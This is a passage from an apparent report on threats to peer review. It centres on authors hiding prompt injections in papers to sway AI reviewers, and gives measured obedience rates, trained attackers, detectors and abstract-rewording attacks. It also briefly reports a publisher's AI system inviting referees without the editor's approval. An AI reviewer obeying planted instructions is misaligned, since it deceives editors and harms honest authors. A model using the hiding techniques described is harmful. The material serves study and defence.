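Lloyd's remedies include sending login codes periodically, encouraging people to register institutional addresses, confirming their affiliation through the university's login system, and looking for implausible publication histories. These are meant to make it harder for paper mills to maintain the many fake identities they need. Conference rules still give institutional addresses a lot of weight, even though the OpenReview impostors had them. NeurIPS (2026) tells participants that OpenReview automatically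 activates new profiles with an institutional address, while profiles without one can wait up to two weeks for moderation.

Shah and colleagues recommend that platforms ask reviewers to log in with the same account or address used to submit the papers they claim to have written. An impostor can copy someone's publication list from a web page but can't easily get into their account. The researcher registry ORCID offers limited protection because it doesn't verify identities or stop one person from registering twice. For newcomers with no papers on the platform, Shah and colleagues suggest that an established researcher vouch for each newcomer and face consequences if the newcomer turns out to be fake.

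Strict identity checks could exclude honest reviewers who have no university affiliation. In its draft *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, STM, the publishers' trade association, therefore asks for alternative ways to verify people. Reviewers may also have good reasons to hide their names from authors. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes that an organisation privately link every review to a verified person, who could still use a pseudonym publicly.

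### Conflicts of interest and who does the assigning

A reviewer with a verified identity may still be the author's friend. NeurIPS hides a submission from anyone who has shared an institution with one of its authors in the past three years. It also counts family members, doctoral advisers and their students, and co-authors from the past three years as conflicts. Authors can abuse these rules by declaring a false conflict to keep a strict reviewer off their paper. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review for this, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bans declaring unsubstantiated conflicts.

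Conflict rules can't catch collusion between strangers, because they have no shared employer or publications for a check to find. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe public posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers look for strangers to trade favours with at a named conference. Each bids on the other's paper and, if assigned it, gives it a high score.

The people who assign reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. ICML bars anyone with close ties to a paper's authors from helping to decide on it, including the programme chairs who run the conference. The roles are harder to separate when a publisher earns a fee for each paper it accepts and its own software invites the reviewers. *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* (Singh Chawla, 2026) reports that Michael Okun, an editor at a Frontiers journal, resigned after the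 publisher's AI system invited referees without asking him. Two of them accepted although, according to Okun, they had no relevant expertise. When an expert Okun had invited also accepted, the system cancelled Okun's other invitations.

Frontiers replied that editors can pause the invitations at any time, acknowledged that this had not been clear in Okun's case, and began an internal review. The story shows that a named editor may have less control over the choice of reviewers than readers would assume, though nothing in it suggests that an author influenced the system.

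### Assigning reviewers partly at random

Conference software usually scores each reviewer-paper pair for similarity, based on the reviewer's past work and bids, and then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. A reviewer who knows this can bid so as to be almost certain of getting a particular paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a cap on the probability of any single pairing.

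Call the similarity between reviewer r and paper p S(r,p), and the probability that r gets p F(r,p). The software chooses the probabilities that make the sum of S(r,p) × F(r,p), over all pairs, as large as possible within these limits:

- F(r,p) is between 0 and the cap Q for every pair.
- Each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than the number of papers that person can review.
- Each paper's probabilities add up to exactly the number of reviews it needs.

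This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The organisers can also set a lower cap for a suspicious pair.

Suppose there are three reviewers and three papers, each paper needs one review, and each reviewer can take one paper. Reviewer A wants to help the author of paper 1. A's honest similarity with that paper is 0.3, but an eager bid raises it to 0.9:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
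|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | **0.9** | 0.3 | **0.6** |
| Reviewer B | **0.7** | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Reviewer C | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.7** |

Without a cap, the best assignment is A to paper 1, B to paper 2 and C to paper 3, which totals 2.4. With A's honest score, A would have been assigned to paper 3, so the bid got A the intended paper.

When Q is 0.5, the best solution gives each pairing in bold a probability of 0.5 and the rest zero. The expected total is half the sum of the bold numbers, or 2.15, about 90% of 2.4.

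The software then has to turn these probabilities into an actual assignment without giving A two papers and leaving C with none, as a separate coin flip for each paper could. The algorithm traces a loop through the uncertain pairings, here A–1–B–2–C–3 and back to A. It raises every other probability along the loop and lowers the ones in between by the same amount, until at least one reaches 0 or 1. In this example, one step settles every pairing. One direction produces the assignment worth 2.4, and the other assigns A to paper 3, B to paper 1 and C to paper 2, for a total of 1.9. The algorithm picks the direction at random, with odds that keep each pairing's overall probability at F, which here means 50–50. For a real conference, it repeats this until no uncertain pairings remain.

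In such a small example, A's false bid gains nothing, because the cap spreads the papers so widely that A would also have had a 50% chance of getting paper 1 with an honest bid. At a large conference, a false bid can still raise a reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper from almost zero to Q.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on similarity scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, bidding this way raised the success rate of the paper's eighth-best match from 0% without bidding to 100%, while the cap limited it to 50%. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time without the cap.

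The cap applies to each pairing separately, so it doesn't stop several ring members from bidding for the same paper and filling all three of its reviewer places. Jecmen and colleagues partly address this with a rule that no two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, can share a paper. With random groups of 15, adding this rule reduced similarity no further than the cap already had. But the organisers have to know the groups, and no assignment method stops two colluders from praising each other's papers once they get them.

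AAAI-26 used a more elaborate version. The method, from Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, includes the 2020 version as a special case. It adds penalties for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers and for past co-authors who would review the same paper, and a reward for having reviewers from different regions. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, compare its first-round results with what the previous year's method would have done with the same 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers:

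| | Previous method | AAAI-26 method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible similarity | 100% | 97.2% |
| Pairs who bid on and would review each other's papers | 950 | 0 |
| Pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper | 1,028 | 158 |

Many of the 950 pairs were probably honest specialists in the same small field. Removing them did little harm, but a ring of three can avoid the rule if A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Bids also still strongly influenced assignments. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on.

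That influence could be a serious weakness. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences of up to 10,000 reviewers. With random assignment, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. This rose to 71.0% when the conference granted 30% of members' bids on one another's papers. A larger reviewer pool weakens the ring under random assignment, but when bids count, the ring keeps some of its advantage however large the pool gets.

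Assigning reviewers at random may also make colluders trust each other less. In Xing and Brian's model, a reviewer who receives a partner's paper gains nothing directly by praising it, because the review of their own paper depends on what the partner does. Strangers cooperate only if they can spot cheats and exclude them from later deals. Under random assignment, nobody in the group can tell whether a partner who didn't get the paper bid and lost or never bid.

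The result of the draw must also stay secret. In November 2025, a software bug at OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers of one review system replaced the compromised chairs on nine papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025).

### Looking for rings in the bids

A conference that could identify rings from their bids would not need to give up any similarity. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. They used real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, and a partly artificial dataset about four times as large. They assumed that the existing bids were honest, planted rings of different sizes, and varied how many of one another's papers the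 members bid on. They then ran several algorithms that search for groups with unusually dense connections, including one that had detected fake followers on Twitter.

The algorithms found some large, blatant rings. They did badly on smaller ones, even when all ten members bid on all of each other's papers. The best algorithm's output overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A detector that flagged ten people, five of them in a ten-person ring, would score about the same.

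Rings that escaped detection still often got their papers reviewed by allies. In the real bids, members reviewed up to 30% of the ring's papers, and 54% of members had at least one paper reviewed by an ally. The figures for the other dataset were 24% and 35%.

Honest specialists also bid on one another's papers. In the larger dataset, some groups of four supposedly honest reviewers had made every possible bid on the group's papers. Organisers who relied on an algorithm to flag such groups would accuse innocent people, so the researchers say organisers should investigate by hand before acting.

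The study used only bids and authorship, so adding publication histories or text similarity might help. It also had no confirmed rings to learn from. But detectors also did poorly when Xing and Brian later simulated colluders who hid their bids among ordinary ones, spread them around a ring and manipulated the similarity scores. None scored above 0.322 on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder without accusing anyone else. The collusion pushed out 70 papers by honest authors but barely changed the average quality of accepted papers, so the conference's overall statistics would not have revealed it.

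### Who controls an AI reviewer

If a research agent or its operator (the person or company running it) also runs the reviewer, choosing a lenient model may be enough to get a favorable review, without a fake identity or a friend. At Agents4Science, Gemini gave the same papers far higher scores than GPT-5 did. The operator could also instruct the reviewer to focus on the paper's strengths, or leave failed experiments out of the files it receives. In all of these cases, the finished review might look normal.

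So the venue should run the reviewer, as AAAI-26 did. The team planning the Alignment journal notes that publishers generally prefer AI tools built into their own platforms, which they can audit, to chatbots that participants choose themselves.

The venue could also draw the reviewing model at random. Suppose it has five models from different developers, and an author has found a way to get high marks from one of them. If the venue picks one model per paper with equal odds, the author has a 20% chance of getting that model. If it makes three independent draws, that model has a 10.4% chance of filling at least two of the three places. Jecmen and colleagues' rule against reviewers from the same group would reduce that chance to zero if each model family counted as a group. The model would then get one of the three places 60% of the time, but the other two reviewers could outvote it.

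The protection wears off when an author can try repeatedly. If each submission has a probability Q of meeting the favoured reviewer, it has a probability 1 − Q of missing it. With independent draws, k submissions all miss with probability (1 − Q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)^k:

| Q | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 5 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
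| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, but a person can write only so many papers. A research agent can produce ten versions of a paper with little effort, even before it learns anything from the reviews. A venue could keep the same reviewers for every version of a paper, but it would have to recognise reworded versions. It could also limit how many papers each operator submits, but only if it knows who the operators are. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) points to research on bots that register accounts in bulk and argues that someone could acquire large numbers of verifiable university addresses. A limit per email address would therefore do little to restrict an operator's submissions.

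The small pool of AI reviewers is another problem. A conference with 10,000 human reviewers can make Q tiny, but the number of capable models is limited, and running a thousand copies of one model doesn't make the pool more varied. Models with different names may also be versions of the same underlying system or share blind spots.

A venue might adapt identity checks by having the developer certify which model wrote a review. This would stop someone from passing off a weaker model as a stronger one, but it wouldn't show that the review was independent. The certified model could be the one that wrote the paper, or the author could have written its instructions. As with the confirmation links at OpenReview, the check would be accurate but wouldn't show who was behind the review. A conflict rule for AI reviewers would have to cover cases where the author and reviewer share a model family or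 an operator, and cases where the reviewing model helped with the research.

A record of how the venue produced the review would be more useful than a certificate. It would need to include:

- the exact model version and settings, since a developer can change a model without changing its name
- the full instructions, and who wrote them
- everything else the model received, including files, search results and the output of any tools, and who supplied it
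- every review the model generated for the paper, so that nobody can quietly discard the harsh ones

In *AI reviewing experiment*, NeurIPS promises to log all inputs and outputs, and to replace names with random strings, for a 2026 experiment on how reviewers use language models. This log is for research, but a venue could keep a similar one to settle disputes. The venue could keep the log private so that authors wouldn't see the prompt, and let an independent auditor check it when someone complains.

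A complete record would also allow a test that is impossible with human reviewers. The auditor could rerun the same model on the same material, perhaps twenty times, and see whether the original score was typical. An original score far above the rest would suggest that somebody had picked the best of many attempts or altered the result. If all the scores were equally high, the auditor would still have to check whether the instructions or files had inflated them. The test works only while the developer keeps that version of the model available.

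## Papers that give instructions to the reviewer

Some authors have used the text of their papers to tell an AI reviewer what to conclude. The author writes most of the text the reviewer reads, even when the venue runs its own reviewer, picks the model at random and logs everything.

### How hidden instructions came to light

In July 2025, two reporters searched preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the server arXiv. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reports that 17 of them contained hidden text telling AI tools to review the paper favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. According to the extract quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the instructions were one to three sentences long. Some asked only for praise, while one told AI readers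 to recommend the paper for its "exceptional novelty" and other strengths.

Nature separately found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* says the idea may have come from a November 2024 social media post, in which a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia suggested that authors getting harsh AI-written reviews could hide guidance for the AI in their papers. One of the preprints with hidden instructions appeared the next month.

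Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, analysed 18 manuscripts and sorted the hidden text into four types. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, describe these types as commands to override earlier instructions, attempts to change the model's role, combinations of the two, and formatted lists of requirements for the review. The last type is the least obvious because it resembles the guidelines a conference might give its reviewers.

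When Nikkei's story came out, a KAIST professor who had co-written one of the papers called the hidden commands inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST*. A Waseda professor defended the commands. Authors withdrew several of the other papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them.

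In the best-documented case, the Taylor & Francis journal Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering published a paper in October 2026 that contained a command to write a positive review and avoid mentioning anything negative. The paper was by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026) reports in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, pointed out the command on LinkedIn. The publisher investigated and retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

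According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarises reporting by Retraction Watch, the researchers confirmed that they had added the instruction to the data-availability statement of a revised manuscript, in white one-point type. Since it was a revision, they had probably already received one round of reviews. The journal's typesetting presumably replaced their formatting, which made the text visible, and nobody at the journal noticed before publication.

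Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes another hidden instruction, found by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research. A figure in one preprint contained a tiny text box, in the same colour as the graph, that asked for a "balanced but ultimately good" review. An editor would find such a review less suspicious than pure praise. Brown searched Google Scholar for typical phrases and then searched the PDF for the word "Ignore". This method only catches instructions with familiar wording, so the number of known cases is a minimum, as it was for the two attempts at Agents4Science.

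These discoveries show that authors tried to manipulate reviews but not that they succeeded. Nobody outside the venues knows which of these papers an AI system reviewed, or whether the hidden text changed the result.

### The argument that it was a trap

The Waseda professor told Nikkei that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I." On this view, the hidden instruction is a trap for reviewers who break the rules by giving the paper to a chatbot. They will return a strangely glowing review, while reviewers who read the paper themselves will never see the instruction.

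The complaint behind the hidden instructions, that some reviewers use AI, is reasonable. The biologist Timothée Poisot received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of "a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure". His first reaction to the hidden instructions was that they were brilliant, because reviewers who used AI were not playing fair either.

Lin replies that the instructions were consistently self-serving, which points to an intention to manipulate. An author setting a real trap would ask for something harmless but recognisable, such as an unusual phrase, and could later show it to the editor. Some conference organisers have since set traps of this kind. A request for praise makes a poor trap because a favourable review might come from a chatbot that obeyed or from a person who liked the paper. An author who received a favourable review would also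 have little reason to report it.

The defence also depends on the publisher banning AI in peer review, which not every publisher does. Lin notes that Elsevier prohibits it entirely, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. When the venue itself runs the AI reviewer, as AAAI-26 did, there is no lazy reviewer to catch, so a prompt asking for a good review can only be an attempt to influence the result. New guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

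### Why the instruction reaches the model

As with any prompt injection, the model receives the paper in the same input as the venue's instructions, usually after software has extracted the text from a PDF. Markers show where the paper begins, and developers train models to prioritize the venue's instructions, but that training only creates a tendency, which a sentence in the paper can still override.

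Authors can hide an instruction in a PDF because the file stores characters separately from the directions for drawing them. White or one-point type is practically invisible on the page, but software still extracts the characters. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a subtler mismatch in the font itself. A person saw an ordinary copyright notice where the software extracted an instruction, which left no suspicious blank space.

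Courts have the same problem. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel has warned that an AI tool summarising a legal brief reads everything in the file's text layer, including text the judge can't see. Masnick and Moody quote this warning in *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts. The quote appears in an August 2026 story about a litigant who hid instructions in filings and hid more after the court caught them.

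### How this differs from flattery and bribes

Human authors also try to influence the people who judge their work. In a cover letter, an author tells the editor why the paper matters, but the editor knows who wrote the letter and why. Some flatter likely reviewers by citing them generously, which may put a reviewer in a good mood but still leaves the decision to the reviewer.

Putting instructions to the reviewer in a paper is most like offering a bribe, because both are meant to replace the reviewer's judgement altogether. But a bribe costs money, the author has to find out who the reviewer is, and a reviewer who refuses can report the offer.

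Embedding an instruction in a paper takes almost no effort, and the author doesn't need to know who the reviewer is for it to work. The same instruction reaches every reviewer who uses a susceptible model. Lin points out that it also reaches other software that processes papers, such as plagiarism detectors and citation indexes.

The person responsible for the review may never see the instruction. Someone who pastes a paper into a chatbot can submit a manipulated review in good faith, whereas a bribed reviewer knows that the review is dishonest. If the manipulated review is as detailed and polite as the others, the area chair has no reason to doubt it.

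### How often models obey

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well embedded instructions work. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues took 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, half accepted and half rejected, and hid several sentences urging acceptance on every page. On a ten-point scale, the average score rose by about 0.3 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and hardly changed with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-4o mini gave one paper a 1 because it detected the hidden text.

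The user's prompt affected the review score more than the author's hidden text did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to recommend rejection, the average score it gave fell by about 1.4 points, and the hidden text reversed only part of that drop.

Li and colleagues tested newer models. They collected 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, and had 12 models review each one with and without a single instruction, hidden by the font trick. They then looked at the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The ranges below cover the three conferences:

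| AI reviewer | Release | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, followed the papers' instructions about as often as a Gemini model from a year earlier, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better. The last column makes GPT-5.4 look slightly more resistant than it is, because it scores papers harshly and many of their scores probably had further to rise. But its scores rarely rose at all, and some of the increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

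Embedded instructions can also make a model miss real problems. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a urology paper with planted flaws. Hidden text praising the paper raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%, and lowered the share that caught every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. An editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would still be misled. The study used versions of a single paper, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

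In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts. They first asked each model whether to accept or reject each manuscript, then hid text in it that pushed for the opposite answer. The recommendation changed in 84.4% of the 720 tests. DeepSeek-V3 reversed its recommendation every time, and Claude Opus 4, the most resistant, did so 57.2% of the time.

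The models had initially accepted nearly every manuscript, so in 643 of the 720 tests the hidden text was an instruction to reject, which a saboteur might add but an author would not. In the other 77 tests it was an instruction to accept, and it worked 58 times (75%). Tomazini and colleagues didn't rerun the unaltered manuscripts, so a few of these reversals might have happened without the hidden text.

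### Attackers who vary the wording or practise

The good results for recent models come from a test with one short, well-known instruction. Li and colleagues varied the wording for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the strongest version almost completely controlled the outcome. They found that the wording mattered more than where the text appeared or how often they repeated it.

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 instructions, some of them disguised, on 1,136 papers. They counted an attack as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point out of ten. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time, more than on any other model they tested. Li and colleagues' instruction had failed about nine times in ten on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the same company released within weeks of Sonnet 4.5. The two models are different, but the wider variety of attacks in Zhao and colleagues' study probably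 explains some of the gap.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also responded very differently in two studies. It ignored the hidden text in Bonifazi and colleagues' experiment, but in Choi and colleagues' experiment the score it gave rose from 2.5 to 5 on a five-point scale. So one experiment isn't enough to show that a model resists hidden instructions.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models are often easier to manipulate because they are better at following instructions. One of the weakest models they tested, a small version of DeepSeek, had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but mainly because it often failed to produce a usable review. GPT-5.4's results in the other benchmark are evidence against a simple link between a model's capability and how easily it can be manipulated. Developers can evidently train a capable model to ignore at least the familiar attacks.

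A determined attacker would practise. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, trained a small language model to write insertions of 8 to 12 sentences tailored to each paper. It practised on an open-source AI reviewer, and the researchers then tried its insertions on commercial models it had never practised against, using 300 papers:

| AI reviewer | Mean score, clean → attacked | Accepts papers that deserved rejection, clean → attacked |
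|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 → 7.54 | 24.5% → 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.24 → 7.41 | 19.9% → 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.56 → 6.17 | 32.7% → 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 again resisted better than the Gemini models, but it accepted over half of the papers it should have rejected. So recent models from some developers seem to resist a simple, familiar instruction much better than older ones, but a practised attacker can still have a large effect on them. The newest model in these tests dates from May 2026, and later ones may do better.

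A research agent could practise like this without the venue seeing any of the attempts. The attacking model in Xin and colleagues' study was tiny by current standards, with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Averaging several reviews from one model may not help either. The open-source system that Xin and colleagues used writes four reviews per paper. In a group of 140 attacked papers, the standard deviation of the four scores fell from 0.88 to 0.09. Usually all four reviews gave the paper a 6, just enough for acceptance. Their wording stayed as varied as before, so they would have looked independent to an editor. A venue could treat such close agreement as a warning sign, although good papers will sometimes show it too.

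### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The most direct defence against hidden text is to check whether the software reads the same text as a human reader. The venue turns each page into an image, uses character recognition to read what is visible, and compares the result with the text stored in the file. White type, tiny type and remapped fonts should all show up as differences.

A venue could also skip the comparison and give the AI reviewer only the text recovered from the image. The author could then no longer send the model a message that a person looking at the page would not see. But character recognition makes mistakes with equations and small labels, and the reviewer might attribute those mistakes to the author.

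The comparison would also produce false alarms. PDFs can contain invisible text for legitimate reasons, such as descriptions of figures for blind readers, so someone has to check each mismatch before accusing anybody. Li and colleagues did not test this or any other defence against their font trick.

Figures are harder to protect. Many models now process images directly, and Zhao and colleagues changed a figure's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, which raised the scores from three small open-source models. These changes contain no text to extract. The method needs full access to the model's internals, so for now it threatens venues that use a public model more than those that use a private one.

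### Scanning for instructions

Software can also search a submission for text that looks like an instruction. Searching for familiar phrases, as Brown did, takes almost no compute, but authors can easily evade it by rewording their instructions.

General-purpose safety filters do badly at catching these instructions because they look for things like hate speech, and a request for a good review is polite. Detectors built for prompt injection can also fail by rejecting good papers. Xin and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, which can read only about 500 tokens (words and pieces of words) at a time, so they checked each paper in sections and rejected it if any section was flagged. This kept out most of the bad papers, but also 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance.

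PaperGuard, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, compares passages by meaning. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the paper into short passages and separate figures, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares these with the embeddings of known attacks and picks out the closest matches.
3. A language model reads each match and decides whether it is an active instruction or only a discussion of one.

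Splitting the paper is important because one malicious sentence barely changes the embedding of a whole document. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on attacks they had planted, half of which used patterns missing from its library, and on 17 of the preprints that Lin had analysed:

| Detector | Planted attacks caught | Clean papers wrongly flagged | Real preprints caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety filter | 0% | 0% | 0 of 17 |
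| Language model asked to look for manipulation | 100% | 100% | 11 of 17 |
| PaperGuard's embedding search | 92.9% | 0% | 17 of 17 |

The language model flagged every clean paper in the main test, which makes it useless there, but raised no false alarms in the test with real preprints. Its results evidently depend heavily on its setup. PaperGuard is clearly the best of the three, but the real preprints were probably an easy test for it because their wording had been public for months and closely resembled known attacks.

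If a detector flags none of n clean papers in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 clean papers that is 1%, which at a conference with 23,000 papers, like AAAI-26, could put up to about 230 honest papers under suspicion. Papers on AI safety would be especially at risk, since many of them quote attacks as examples. The third step is supposed to prevent such false alarms, but it relies on another language model, which reads text the author wrote and might be open to manipulation.

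Zhao and colleagues did not train an attacker to evade their detector. A research agent with a copy of the detector could keep rewording an instruction until it went undetected, just as Xin and colleagues' attacker learned to raise scores.

### Telling the model to ignore the paper's instructions

Venues could try to make the reviewer more resistant to such instructions, most simply by warning it. Tomazini and colleagues repeated their tests, this time asking the reviewer to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The overall share of changed recommendations fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%, and they conclude that warnings do not meaningfully help.

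Their detailed results are a bit more encouraging for the kind of cheating an author would attempt. When the hidden text asked for acceptance, the warning reduced its success from 58 of 77 tests (75%) to 31 (40%). With Claude Opus 4, the hidden text succeeded in 3 of 32 tests, down from 15. The number of tests is small, and a 40% success rate is still far too high to rely on the warning.

Detecting the hidden instruction did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from following it. After the warning, the model reported hidden text in 61.1% of the manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. A venue could use separate software to stop the review whenever the model mentions an instruction, so that the decision no longer depends on the model's score.

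Asking for a stricter review is even less useful. In Choi and colleagues' tests, two of the three models still recommended acceptance every time. The third recommended minor revisions and gave the paper higher scores than it would otherwise have received.

Xin and colleagues also tried putting a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any other input. Against their trained attacker, the reviewer still accepted 43.6% of the papers that deserved rejection, compared with 48.3% without the warning. SecAlign, a method that trains a model to follow its real task over commands in the material it reads, lowered the rate to 40.5%. The same reviewer accepted 30.1% of such papers without an attack, so more than half of the increase caused by the attack remained even with SecAlign.

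### Training the reviewer against an attacker

Xin and colleagues' own defence, SafeReview, makes the attacker and the reviewer improve together. In each round, the attacking model writes eight different insertions for a paper. The reward for each is

reward = score with the insertion − score of the clean paper

and training makes the attacking model more likely to write insertions that beat the average of the eight. Then the reviewer has its turn. The researchers show it an attacked paper along with two reviews, one it wrote for the clean version and one it wrote under attack. They train it to prefer the first. The improved reviewer becomes the next target, and the process repeats.

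They trained on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested on 1,286 ICLR papers, with three different attacking models. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted papers that deserved rejection:

| Attacking model | No defence | One round of training | SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | – | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
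| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |

SafeReview undid roughly half of the damage. Further rounds added only one to four percentage points to the gain from the first. After training, the reviewer did no worse on clean papers, a common worry with this kind of defence, and it wrongly rejected fewer good ones.

The larger Qwen attacker did more damage than the smaller one before and after the training. If this pattern continues, a venue would have to train against attackers at least as capable as the research agents that submit to it. It would also need a model it can retrain, but most venues would probably rent a commercial model and depend on its developer for the training.

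### Instructions in plain sight

Comparing the page with the extracted text can only catch hidden instructions. An instruction in ordinary black type appears in both versions, so the check misses it. Including a visible instruction would be reckless with human reviewers, but when AI systems write and review the papers, there may be nobody to look at the page. The command in the Taylor & Francis paper was visible once the journal had published it, and it still took a reader from another field to report it.

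PaperGuard and similar detectors compare meanings, so they could catch a blunt command in visible text. They would have more trouble with text that could be honest, because authors often address reviewers directly, for example when they reply to earlier criticism or fill in a checklist. If an author explains why a missing experiment doesn't matter, a model might treat the explanation as an instruction not to raise the issue, while a human reviewer can disagree with it. A detector strict enough to block that explanation would also block many honest ones.

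Authors can also put instructions to the reviewer outside the manuscript. Bonifazi and colleagues suggest testing instructions placed in metadata, references and supplementary files. Letting an AI reviewer check the code and data behind a paper gives the author more places to put instructions, because the reviewer will also read comments, file names and logs, which people rarely look at closely.

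Some changes of wording raise an AI reviewer's score without giving it instructions, and none of these scans would flag them.

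## Tuning a paper to the reviewer's score

An author can seek a higher score from an AI reviewer without hiding text or embedding instructions in the paper. The author can reword the paper until its score rises, resubmit it until it gets a lucky score, or train a writing model on the reviewer's scores. None of these methods has to improve the research. They are also harder to ban than embedded instructions, because honest authors edit, resubmit and learn from reviews too.

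### Rewording the paper

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested how much rewriting only the abstract can raise a paper's AI review score. They took 80 rejected conference papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science. A language model rewrote each abstract, about 3.5% of the text, and the team searched for versions that an AI reviewer scored higher. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the altered one, and counted a success only if the average score rose by more than chance would easily explain.

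They succeeded with about 38% of the papers. When they succeeded, the rating rose by an average of 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate was above 50% for papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. For each paper, the search took about five minutes and cost a dollar.

The 38% figure is somewhat inflated. It counts a paper if any of three kinds of rewriting worked, and one of them let the model exaggerate the paper's claims. Because each paper had three chances at a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, up to 15% of papers could also have succeeded by luck. But the most effective kind of rewriting had to stay faithful to the paper, so exaggeration can't be the main explanation.

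*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at ICML 2026, tests a method that doesn't use search. A language model receives a whole paper and one AI review of it, then rewrites the paper once, for about 25 cents. Baumann, Pei and colleagues call this "paper laundering". Across 60 ICLR 2026 papers and 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten.

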